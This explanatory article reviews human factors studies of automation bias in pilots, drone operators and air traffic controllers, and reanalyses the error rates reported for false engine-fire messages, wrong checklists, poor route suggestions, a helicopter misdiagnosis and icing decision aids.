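# How often pilots, drone operators and air traffic controllers act on wrong automated cues or miss events the automation does not announce

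## What counts as an error in these studies, and what probability does it estimate?

Pilots, drone operators and air traffic controllers work with automation that monitors part of the job, warns them of trouble and often recommends a response. The automation is usually right. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have put these operators in simulators, made the automation fail on purpose, and counted how often they acted on a wrong cue or missed an event the automation did not announce. The researchers call this tendency automation bias. The percentages from these experiments measure different things, depending on what the researchers counted as an error and what they divided by.

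In one of the experiments, pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters programmed the alerting display to announce a nonexistent engine fire. They had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). None of the other indicators supported the warning (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, 2017), yet pilots shut down a working engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

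The fire message is an automated cue, which is any alert, directive, diagnosis or recommendation that a machine gives an operator. Shutting down the engine was a commission error, which means acting on a wrong automated cue although other available information contradicts it. Suppose instead that the engine is on fire and the gauges show it, but the alerting display stays blank. A pilot who does nothing because no message appeared makes an omission error, a failure to respond to an event because the automation did not announce it. Silence counts as a cue here because operators take it to mean that all is well. The fire is an unannounced event, meaning a failure, deviation or conflict that the automation should have flagged but did not. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who leaves a slow altitude drift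 uncorrected because no alert sounds, though the altimeter no longer agrees with the flight plan.

The automation differs by workplace. In the cockpit, the flight management system is the computer that holds the route, calculates fuel-efficient paths and can guide the aircraft along them. The alerting display gathers warnings from the engines and other systems on one screen. A drone control station is a console on the ground for directing one or more uncrewed aircraft while watching camera pictures and system gauges. Some stations also have an aid that flags equipment failures. A conflict probe is software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close and warns the controller. Any of these systems can give a false warning or fail to give a true one.

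### Where the two categories came from

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, developed the omission and commission categories in this sense. Their first joint papers on the subject appeared in 1994 and 1996. Their 1998 paper with colleagues, *Automation Bias*, defined the term as omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition later writers repeat. They tested airline pilots in simulated flights that included "opportunities" for each kind of error.

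That definition includes both a behaviour and the reason for it, but a simulator records only the behaviour. When a pilot misses an unannounced event, the record does not show whether the missing alert was the reason or the pilot would have missed it anyway. To find out, researchers need an unaided control, a condition in which people face the same events without the automation.

The words also have an older and broader meaning in human reliability analysis, the branch of risk assessment that quantifies human error. In that field, an omission is a skipped step and a commission is a step done wrongly, whether or not automation is involved. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, give the examples of a control-room operator who skips an alarm check and one who checks the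 wrong alarm. Neither has followed a wrong automated cue, so neither would count as an error in Mosier and Skitka's sense. A table of nuclear "errors of commission" therefore cannot be used to estimate how often pilots obey false warnings.

Researchers also distinguish compliance, which is acting when the automation gives an alert, from reliance, which is taking no precaution while it is silent. Both terms apply whether or not the automation is right. Both behaviors are sensible most of the time, but compliance with a wrong alert can produce a commission error, and reliance during an unannounced event can produce an omission error. The two behaviors can change independently, which an error rate that pools both kinds of error would hide. In their 2017 review, Mosier and colleagues describe experiments in which frequent false alarms made people less ready to act on an alert, though they still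 trusted the automation to catch every real problem. Frequent misses had roughly the opposite effect: people stopped assuming that silence meant no problem but still believed the alarms that did come.

### The conditional probability and its place in a risk calculation

The textbook section *10.4 Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)* defines a human error probability as the probability that an error will occur when someone performs a given task. The usual estimate, as taught in Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), is the number of errors divided by the total number of opportunities for the error. An opportunity is one occasion on which an operator could make the error.

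The automation studies add a condition. They estimate

P(operator errs | automation has failed),

where the bar stands for "given that". Only occasions on which the automation failed go into the denominator. All the occasions on which it worked, and on which following it was correct, stay out.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew eight short trials on a desktop simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. Over the eight trials there were 100 events. The aid gave a wrong directive on six of them and no prompt on another six. Each student with the aid therefore had six opportunities for a commission error and made 3.92 such errors on average, or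 0.65 per opportunity.

A risk analyst needs this number as the second factor in a product:

P(automation fails and operator errs) = P(automation fails) × P(operator errs | automation has failed).

Suppose one directive in 10,000 is wrong and the operator follows a wrong directive with probability 0.65. The probability that a directive is both wrong and followed is then 0.0001 × 0.65 = 0.000065. Out of 100,000 directives, ten would be wrong, and operators would follow six or seven of those.

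The result of this multiplication has the same unit as the failure rate, which here is per directive. Missed alerts need a separate calculation, with their own failure rate and conditional probability. The result is also not a probability of harm, since a crew may notice its mistake and reverse it. The 0.65 comes from an experiment where the aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100, and it may not hold where the aid fails once in 10,000.

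Risk analysts take experimental data of this general kind seriously. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra assembled error data for the US nuclear regulator from simulators, operating records and laboratory experiments, including work from outside the nuclear industry. They did so partly because many older methods lacked a strong basis in data and gave results with large uncertainties.

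Splitting up the students' overall score shows how much the condition matters. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, so their overall error rate was about 11%. The following breakdown is based on the means Skitka reports.

| What the aid did | Events per person | Mean errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 4.97 | 5.6% |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 2.44 | 41% |
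| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 3.92 | 65% |
| All events | 100 | 11.33 | 11.3% |

All four rates correctly describe the same people, but an analyst who used the 11% in the product above would understate the risk from wrong directives nearly sixfold. The breakdown also reveals a mistake in the report. Its discussion gives accuracy on the six unprompted events as 65%, which implies that participants missed 35%. They missed a mean of 2.44 out of six, or 41%, and only that figure fits the overall total. Cases like this are a good reason to use counts, where a source gives them, rather than percentages.

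### Persons, crews and events

The percentage of pilots who err at least once can differ greatly from the percentage of events on which pilots err. Suppose ten pilots each get five false alerts, for 50 opportunities to err. If six pilots err on one alert each and the other four never err, 60% of pilots erred, but they erred on only 6 of the 50 opportunities, or 12%. If every pilot errs on three of the five alerts, they erred on 30 of the 50 opportunities, or 60%, and 100% of pilots erred at least once.

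The share of people who err at least once also rises with the number of opportunities, even when nobody becomes more error-prone. If errors are independent and each opportunity has error probability p, the chance of at least one error in n opportunities is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, the chance of at least one error in six opportunities is 47%.

The student data show the same spread. The percentages in Skitka's report convert to these counts for the 39 students in the analysis: one made no commission errors, two made one, seven made two, six made three, five made four, nine made five and nine made all six. That comes to 153 errors in 234 opportunities, or 65%. Also, 97% of the students erred at least once and 23% erred every time, but only the 65% belongs in the risk calculation, because it is the error rate per opportunity.

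In studies with professional crews, each pilot often meets only one false alert, so the share of pilots who erred equals the share of opportunities that ended in error. Such data cannot show whether all pilots have a middling chance of erring or some nearly always err and others almost never do. When each person answers several times, that person's answers resemble each other, so 234 opportunities from 39 students carry less information than single answers from 234 students. Confidence intervals have to allow for this extra variation between people, which statisticians call overdispersion.

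Errors are also harder to count when people work in crews. In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, with one member of each pair as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both monitored the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a pair produced one response per event, just as a single student did. The natural unit is therefore the crew (96 in all, counting each student who worked alone as a crew) rather than the student (144). The report nevertheless gives 51% as the share of "participants" who made at least one omission error, so it is not entirely clear which denominator was used. (The mean was 1.85 omission errors out of six, or 31% of opportunities, so the share of participants who erred is again quite different from the share of events missed.) Popular accounts can be even less precise. In describing an experiment on engine shutdowns,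 Aviation Today compares 25% of "the pilots" who had paper checklists with 75% of "the crews" who had automatic ones, and those percentages have different denominators if a crew is two people.

### What the score records

Skitka's first experiment had unusually explicit rules for which behaviour counted as an error. A commission error was any response consistent with the wrong directive, and an omission error was a complete failure to respond. A student who noticed an unprompted event but pressed the wrong button did not make an omission error, because even a wrong response showed awareness. Requiring the correct response could only have raised the omission rate.

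Time limits also affect what counts as an error, and are sometimes easy to overlook. The gauges in that experiment returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed a button, so a student who would have looked in the twelfth second counted as having missed the event. Time limits matter more in air traffic control, because a controller may spot a conflict unaided but too late to separate the aircraft comfortably. One study might score this as a slow detection and another as a miss, so the same controllers could have a low or a high error rate depending on the cut-off.

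Other studies score an outcome, such as whether the aircraft stalled (lost lift because the wing met the air at too steep an angle). Outcomes are further than button presses from the conditional probability defined above, because they also depend on what happens after the decision. A pilot can accept a wrong recommendation and still recover before the stall, or reject it and stall through poor handling. Using a stall rate as P(operator errs | automation has failed) would therefore mix two steps of the risk calculation that an analyst normally wants to keep separate.

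The last choice is whether to count an error only when evidence against the cue was available. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias requires such evidence. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction may be showing bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. This seems right, and it is why the second half of the definition of commission error used here requires contradicting evidence. Not every author includes this requirement. In their 2017 review, Mosier and colleagues describe commission errors simply as incorrectly following an automated directive or recommendation, which could include cases where the operator had no means of knowing better. Rates based on this broader wording give some indication of how often operators follow bad automation, but less of how often they could have avoided doing so.

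Information that contradicts an automated cue can be more or less available. Skitka's students had the gauges and the map on the same screen as the aid, and the experimenters had told them that these were always accurate. Mosier (2009) notes in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that in real cockpits the data a pilot would need to check a system are often obscured, buried beneath the surface of a display or not shown at all. The task is harder when the contradicting reading is two menus down than when it is beside the alert, but an experimenter could accurately describe the information as available in both cases.

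An operator can also have the information in view without taking it in. Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which they are aware of it and follow the machine anyway. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a button press. Eye-tracking only partly helps. In an experiment by Dietrich Manzey, described by Mosier and colleagues, people who committed the error had spent less time looking at the relevant information than people who avoided it, but Manzey suspected that some of them had looked at it without taking it in.

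## How often do pilots act on a false warning or a wrong checklist?

The nonexistent engine fire comes from simulations in which Mosier and colleagues tested whether professional pilots would shut down an engine in response to a wrong automated cue. They reported in 1992 on crews whose electronic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine, in 1998 on pilots flying alone who received the false fire message, and in 2001 on two-person crews who received the same message. The rates usually quoted from this work are 75% for the checklist and 100% for the fire message, both higher than the 65% for Skitka's students. But the 75% probably comes from four crews, and the 100% comes from one event of a kind that pilots train to act on quickly.

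### The checklist that named the wrong engine

Around 1990, NASA's Ames Research Center was testing electronic replacements for the paper checklists that airline crews use at each stage of a flight and in emergencies. Unlike paper, an electronic checklist can keep track of skipped items. But Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned in *Electronic Checklists* that such systems may solve some problems and create others.

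Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, evaluated two electronic checklist designs in Ames's Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator, with a paper checklist as the control. The manual-sensed version required the crew to acknowledge each item after completing it, while the automatic-sensed version marked completed items by itself. Twelve crews from one major airline flew simulations designed to resemble ordinary airline flights.

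Skitka, who later modelled a questionnaire on the 1992 paper, describes its task as deciding which of two engines was more badly damaged and needed to be shut down. The automated monitoring pointed to one engine and the traditional gauges to the other, so a crew that followed the checklist would shut down the better engine and keep the worse one running. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey report that 75% of crews followed the checklist, compared with 25% of crews using a paper one.

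The 1991 and 1992 papers very likely describe the same twelve crews, since they share two authors and both compare two electronic checklists with a paper one. If the experimenters divided the crews evenly, four used each checklist, and the percentages mean three crews out of four and one crew out of four. Both percentages fit groups of four exactly, which is some further evidence for an even division, though not proof.

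With only four crews in each group, the gap between 75% and 25% could easily be due to chance. Suppose the checklist made no difference, and four of the eight crews would have shut down the wrong engine whichever checklist they had. There are 70 ways to choose those four crews, and in 34 of them at least three of the four are in the same group. A split at least as uneven as the one observed would then occur by chance 49% of the time. If one crew in each group had decided differently, the result could have been 50% in both.

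Unlike most work on commission errors, the study included a group of professionals who faced the same event without the automated recommendation. Some of them also picked the wrong engine, so the checklist probably does not account for the whole 75%, though four crews are too few to estimate how much to subtract.

Aviation Today's retelling of these figures does not mention that the engine was the wrong one, and it places the figures directly after the false fire message, so a reader could easily mistake them for another measure of how pilots respond to a false fire warning. The article also leaves out the crews who had the manual-sensed checklist, so readers cannot tell from it whether making pilots acknowledge each item helped.

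Skitka's questionnaire version tests one explanation of why a crew would follow the checklist. She asked 70 students to imagine a bang, smoke and an aircraft that was hard to handle. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting that engine down, but the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. Each student made 18 choices. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied between choices (50%, 80% or 90%, although her report sometimes gives the top value as 99%), as did the distance to an airport (near or far). She scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

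The average was 0.01, or almost no preference. Most students went with whichever source was stated to be more reliable, and when the stated reliabilities were equal, the students showed no significant preference. Skitka concluded that people who commit these errors have mostly failed to check the other source, because people who see both sources do not discount the gauges.

This is a reasonable reading, but it comes from a much easier task. The students did not have to fly an aircraft or find the contradicting evidence themselves, and they were told how far to trust it. The average also hides the fact that, with the same information, some students tended to follow the computer and others tended to go against it. The most common individual scores were about −0.33 and +0.33, which correspond to following the computer in 6 and 12 of the 18 choices.

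### The fire message

The 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Mark Burdick used pilots of glass-cockpit airliners, which have electronic screens in place of most of the dials. Mosier calls it a part-task simulation, meaning that it reproduced only some of the work of the cockpit. The experiment used the false engine fire to test for commission errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey write that all the pilots shut the engine down, but Aviation Today writes "virtually all". Neither the Aviation Today article nor Mosier's later account of the experiment gives the number of pilots, so "virtually all" can't be converted into a count. The discrepancy hardly matters in a risk calculation, since multiplying a failure rate by 0.95 instead of 1 changes little, but it matters more for the claim that every pilot acted on the message.

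Mosier and colleagues also tested whether accountability would make pilots more careful by varying how far the pilots had to answer for their performance. This had no significant effect. In a later, unplanned analysis, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their interaction with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

People often cite that finding as pointing to a possible remedy for automation bias. But if every pilot shut down the engine in response to the fire message, any difference in errors between pilots who felt accountable and those who did not must come from other events in the flight. The finding also relies on pilots' own reports, and those who had performed well may have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable.

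### Indications the pilots remembered but never had

The pilots' answers afterwards make the shutdowns harder to explain. The pilots said that the message was not enough for a diagnosis and, according to Aviation Today, that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of fire.

When the researchers asked pilots how they had decided to shut down the engine, many recalled other indications of fire that the simulator had never displayed, an effect the researchers named phantom memory. Parasuraman and Manzey put the share at 67%. Mosier writes that pilots recalled several such indicators and used them to justify the shutdown. She attributes this partly to experience, which can lead pilots to see what they expect to see.

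Phantom memory explains much of the apparent contradiction between what the pilots said and what they did. A pilot who believes that a message needs supporting evidence, and who falsely remembers seeing some, sees nothing inconsistent in shutting down the engine. The clearest cases of pilots acting against their own rule are the about a third who reported no phantom indications and still shut down the engine.

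It is less clear when the false memory formed. A pilot might have glanced at the panel during the emergency and mistaken a normal reading for an abnormal one, an error that better displays might prevent. Or the pilot might never have looked, and formed the memory later when someone asked for reasons. In that case, the memory is no guide to what the pilot saw before acting. Investigators cannot tell which happened from an interview after the flight. Either way, a pilot's own report is poor evidence of whether he or she checked a warning, which is a problem for anyone counting commission errors from incident reports.

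### Two pilots in the cockpit

*Air Crews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka, Melisa Dunbar and Lori McDonnell, 2001) tested whether having two pilots, as airliners do, helps catch a false message. The crews also had phantom memories of the false fire.

The paper combines two experiments that ran at about the same time, one with students and one with professional pilots. It describes automation bias as persisting in crews compared with people working alone, but only the student experiment made that comparison. Skitka reported to NASA that the professional pilots in the Ames simulation all flew in two-person crews, with no matching group of single pilots. She ran the student experiment partly to supply the comparison, and in it the second person made no significant difference to either kind of error.

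For professional pilots, the only comparison with flying alone is the 1998 experiment, which used different participants at a different time. Skitka's report gives no commission rate for the professional crews, only the conclusion that automation bias remained a problem for them. So the study supports the claim that professional crews also act on the false fire warning, but it gives no figure for how much a second pilot helps.

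Such a number would have been hard to get from this event in any case. Suppose a single pilot shuts down the engine with probability 0.95, and two pilots check each other perfectly, so that a crew shuts it down only if both, judging independently, would have done so. The probability for the crew is then 0.95² = 0.90, and a small experiment could not distinguish 90% from 95%. If an event fooled a single pilot 65% of the time, the same calculation would give 42% for a crew, and an experiment would have a much better chance of detecting the benefit of a second pilot.

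The 2001 paper also found that the best predictors of a crew's performance were how well it had done on a control leg of the flight and how important the event was. This suggests that some crews were consistently better than others, and that pilots paid more attention to some events than to others. An engine fire is one of the most important events a crew can face. Acting on the false fire warning should therefore have been one of the easier errors to avoid if importance makes pilots more careful, but one of the hardest if it makes them quicker to act.

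### Was shutting down the engine a reasonable choice?

The pilots may have had good reason to obey the message. An engine fire can spread and disable the aircraft, and airline procedures generally treat a fire warning as enough to start the emergency checklist. On this view, the researchers counted it as an error when pilots did what their airlines had trained them to do.

This is partly right, but the training includes more than the shutdown. Aviation Week's *In An Emergency, Trust But Verify, Part 3*, which describes an accident whose crew lost track of which engine had failed, gives the key steps of the engine checklist as identifying, confirming and shutting down the affected engine. Confirming here means checking that it is the right engine, not that the fire is real, but a pilot who did this carefully would have looked at the instruments that showed nothing wrong. The event also differed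 from an ordinary fire warning because the message appeared without any of the five other indications, and pilots trained to respond to the full set are not necessarily trained to respond to the message alone.

A better defence of the pilots is that shutting down the engine was the cheaper mistake. Let p be the probability that the fire is real, given everything on the displays. Let F be the cost of ignoring a real fire and S the cost of shutting down a healthy engine. Shutting down is the better choice when

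p × F > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p > S / (S + F).

If ignoring a real fire is 50 times as bad as shutting down an engine unnecessarily, a pilot should shut down the engine whenever the probability of fire exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A pilot could therefore be right to act on a fire warning that they think is probably false.

Whether p was that high depends on how often a real fire leaves the other indicators normal. Suppose that, before checking those indicators, a pilot would expect a fire message to be right nine times out of ten, and that a false message never disturbs the other five indicators. If only one real fire in 1,000 left all five normal, seeing them normal would reduce the probability of fire to 0.9%, and the engine should stay on. If one in 20 did, perhaps because some indicators respond late, the probability would still be 31%, and shutting down would be clearly right. These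 numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on this rate. Aviation Today does not say what the five indicators were, so it is difficult to say which case is closer to the one the pilots faced.

An unnecessary shutdown is also less dangerous in a four-engined aircraft in cruise than in a twin-engined one close to the ground. In December 1994 a twin-turboprop airliner crashed at Raleigh-Durham, killing 15 of the 20 people aboard, after an ignition light came on during the approach and the captain wrongly concluded that an engine had failed. The pilots in the experiment evidently saw some risk in a shutdown, since they said afterwards that leaving the engine on would have been safer. But they answered at a desk, with no fire message in front of them.

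Skitka recognised a related problem in her own experiments, where the automated directives always recommended doing something, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or doing something else. People who simply prefer to act when they are unsure would therefore look as if they trusted the machine. She ran two more questionnaire studies to separate this preference from trust in the machine.

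In one study, 69 students imagined driving home at night. For half of them, the car's computer reported an overheating engine and advised stopping, while the gauges were normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating and the computer reported no problem. The students showed no overall preference for the computer. In a safe neighbourhood, they tended to follow whichever source indicated a problem and stop. This tendency disappeared in a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping was also risky.

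In the other study, 61 students played the supervisor of a nuclear power plant, where an unnecessary shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of residents. When only the computer indicated a shutdown, students followed the computer in 68% of their choices (average score 0.36). When only the gauges indicated a shutdown, they followed the gauges in 69% (average score −0.38). They therefore shut down the reactor about equally often whichever source indicated it. Their preference for shutting down was stronger when a failure to act might release radioactivity.

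The false engine fire is much like the reactor problem, with an alarming message, normal gauges and a possible catastrophe if the message is true. Part of the 100% rate therefore probably reflects a preference for acting, which a gauge might have triggered as well as a computer. The questionnaires can't show how much, because they tested students reading about a reactor, not airline pilots in a simulator. But a preference for acting would not explain phantom memory, since a pilot who knowingly chose the less serious mistake would have no need to remember indications that were absent.

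This objection has less force against the 1992 checklist study. Both engines were damaged, so a crew that wanted to act could act on either, and the crews with paper checklists had the same wish to act. Any excess of wrong shutdowns in the automatic-checklist group would therefore have to come from the checklist. However, the excess in this study may amount to only two crews.

Haste may also explain part of the result. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier summarises, pilots took longer over a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it when indicators conflicted. Under time pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed less accurately, and conflicting indicators made the effect of the pressure worse. So pilots do not generally ignore contradictions, but they may do so when they think they have no time, as they would after a fire message.

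A simulator may understate the effect of stress. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, a study of the emergency steps that pilots must know by heart, suggests that stress may impair rare tasks, such as shutting down an engine in flight, more than common ones. Because airliners are now so reliable, most pilots have little experience of danger in the air and could perform much like novices in a real emergency.

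Each pilot in the 1998 experiment had only one false fire message, so a rate of 100% would be imprecise. Even if 20 out of 20 pilots had shut down the engine, the true rate for that message could plausibly be as low as 86%. The larger uncertainty is about other messages. Testing more pilots would narrow the estimate for a false fire message with five missing indications, but it would not show what pilots do when the false message concerns a hydraulic pump, when obeying it has an obvious drawback, or when it indicates that a real fire can be ignored. The last case would be especially informative because trust in the automation would favor doing nothing, while the wish to act would favor responding to the fire.

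## How often do pilots accept wrong advice from a decision aid?

When an automated aid proposes a route around bad weather or diagnoses a fault, the pilot has more time than with a fire message, or at least a clearer duty, to judge whether the aid is right. Even so, 4 of 10 airline pilots in a flight-planning exercise chose a poor route that the computer had suggested, and 4 of 12 Army helicopter pilots shut down their only good engine after a display misdiagnosed the fault. Pilots whose aid gave them wrong information about ice stalled on 89% of approaches, but this figure is not the share of pilots who took the advice.

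### A route between two storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) randomly assigned 30 airline pilots to three versions of a computer system for changing an aircraft's route in flight, with ten pilots using each version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially.

In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking points on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The constraints version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. It calculated this suggestion with the limits preset to no turbulence and no rain.

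Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. The experimenters chose the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's suggestion was bad. Thunderstorms lay across the route, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. The computer suggested an eastern route that ran between two severe storms and very close to where forecasters expected another. It treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a narrow gap between storms as clear air. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and the two storms could easily have grown together. A western route was better, though it meant some light turbulence and rain.

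Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route. The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, whose final choice matched the automatic suggestion in each case. (Pilots with the sketching version never saw a suggestion, so their column shows how many arrived at a similar route by themselves.)

| Case | Suggested route | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
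| 1 | North of the storm, reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | North of the storm, faster than south | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | East, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | North of the storm, slightly faster but less cautious | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Pilots in the automatic group followed the suggestion in 26 of 30 cases when it was acceptable and in 4 of 10 when it was poor, so they could evidently tell the difference some of the time. The three pilots in the constraints group are harder to interpret, because the computer offered the eastern route only to pilots who asked for no turbulence and no rain. If they allowed a little of each, it offered the western route. The rate for that group should be based on the number of pilots who received the poor suggestion, which may be less than ten.

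Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group, so the four acceptances do not fit the usual explanation that pilots trust the machine and stop looking. Several pilots found the western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes over its last third. They then took the eastern route by default, without checking the storms on either side of it as closely. One of them said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route.

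Layton and colleagues therefore regard "overreliance" as a shallow label for what happened. These pilots did search for information, but they fell back on the suggestion when their search ended badly. If this account is right, Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias, in which the cue replaces the search for information, covers only some of the ways people come to accept bad advice.

Drawing the route by hand was not a safe alternative either. One pilot in the sketching group planned one leg at a time, choosing each waypoint by the storms near it, and ended up on the same eastern route without any suggestion. Another flew all the way around the east of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and three pilots in that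 group never looked at the map of winds.

The figure of four in ten has since been cited without the one in ten. *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) says that faulty information "induced" roughly 40% of pilots to select poor plans in a cooperative flight-planning study, evidently this one. But if one pilot in ten would pick the poor plan without the suggestion, the suggestion induced closer to 30% to pick it. Even that estimate rests on four pilots out of ten in one group and one out of ten in the other. If the suggestion had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time.

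### A wrong diagnosis in a helicopter

The error in Pritchett's own experiment was more clear-cut, because the advice was factually wrong and following it was fatal. Twelve Army pilots flew a full-motion simulator of the UH-60, a twin-engined helicopter, on an urgent mission to carry medical staff to a crash site. An extra screen above the instrument panel described each of 14 failures as it happened, in varying detail. An experimenter sat beside the pilot and handled the controls as instructed, but never commented on the failures.

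In the last scenario, engine 1 was losing power and engine 2 was keeping the helicopter in the air. The screen showed a diagnosis of a broken drive shaft in engine 2 and an instruction to shut that engine down. The torque gauges, which show how hard each engine is working, contradicted the diagnosis, because torque on engine 2 was high and a broken shaft would have made it low. But a quick look at the instruments could seem to confirm the diagnosis, since engine 1 shows the lower speed in both kinds of failure.

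Pritchett reports what each of the twelve pilots did:

- Five disregarded the screen, carried out the correct procedure and continued safely.
- Four followed the screen without checking the other instruments, shut down the good engine and crashed.
- Two reduced power on the good engine, noticed that the instruments did not agree with the screen, and recovered.
- One reduced power on the good engine, stopped, and landed, explaining that he "could not resolve the conflict."

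All twelve had correctly handled a similar failure earlier in the session, when engine 2 lost power, so they knew the procedure. The scenario just before this one may have made them less cautious, because the screen gave a correct warning that no other instrument could have provided, and pilots who followed it avoided an incident. Half an hour of good advice, some of it impossible to check, is a reasonable approximation of how people learn to trust a reliable aid, but the result applies to pilots who had just benefited from that trust.

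Either 4 of 12 pilots (33%) or 7 of 12 (58%) accepted the wrong advice, depending on whether starting to follow it counts. The higher figure is less certain because the standard procedure for unequal torque also begins by slowly reducing power on the engine with the higher torque, which here was the good one. A pilot who eased that engine back and then stopped could have been following the advice or starting the standard procedure. Pritchett had videotape and a long debriefing to help classify the pilots' responses, but the classification of three pilots still depends on what they meant to do.

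Flying experience did not distinguish the pilots who crashed from the others, since each outcome included pilots with many hours and pilots with few. Pritchett had told some pilots to treat the screen as their primary source on failures and others to treat it as a backup. Such an instruction would be an easy remedy if it worked, but the results of the last scenario are not split by briefing, so they don't show whether it did.

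### Advice about ice on the wing or the tail

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. The two stalls need opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other will probably make it worse. In a wing stall, the pilot pushes the nose down and adds power. The tailplane normally keeps the nose up by pushing the tail down. If it stalls, the nose drops and the pilot has to pull back, according to Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences*. *Wx Watch Iced Up Tails*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), adds that the pilot should retract the flaps to their previous setting and be careful with power, since high power makes the problem worse in some designs.

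Pilots have few ways of finding out which surface has ice on it. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93% of 386 respondents named visual checks as their main way of detecting ice. The response rate was only about 6%, from 6,407 questionnaires. Pilots often cannot see the tailplane, and at night they often cannot see much at all. Bragg and colleagues' project was developing a system that would infer the presence and effect of ice from how the aircraft was flying.

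Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested how pilots responded when an icing decision aid was wrong. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time overall.

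The researchers recorded stalls and early buffet, the shaking that can warn of a stall. Pilots did better with an accurate aid than with none, and much worse with an inaccurate one. The counts in the table are reconstructed from the percentages and the study's design.

| Condition | Early buffet | Stall | Likely counts (buffet, stall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate aid | 7.87% | 18.08% | 17 and 39 of 216 |
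| No aid | 20.56% | 30.00% | 37 and 54 of 180 |
| Inaccurate aid | 73.61% | 88.89% | 53 and 64 of 72 |

Five of the six percentages match these counts exactly, and the sixth is close enough to 39 of 216 (18.06%) to suggest rounding or a misprint. If the counts are right, each of the 18 pilots with an aid received accurate information on 12 of the 16 icing approaches and inaccurate information on the other four. The aid must then also have been wrong on two of the four approaches without ice, because its overall accuracy was 70%.

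The comparison may be flawed. In the reconstructed counts, the unaided group's 180 approaches are all 20 flown by each of nine pilots, including 36 without ice, whereas the other two rows appear to include only approaches with ice. If no unaided pilot stalled without ice, the unaided stall rate was 30% across all approaches but 37.5% (54 of 144) in icing. Aided pilots stalled on about 103 of 288 icing approaches, or 36%, when accurate and inaccurate cases are combined. That is worse than 30% but slightly better than 37.5%. An inaccurate aid was clearly harmful compared with either unaided rate.

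Inaccurate information was most harmful with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions, presumably those involving the tail, where pilots had less knowledge of their own to check the aid against. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the safer choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, were more equivocal, suggesting that a command display might be better in an emergency as urgent as a stall, where a quick response is worth some risk of a wrong one.

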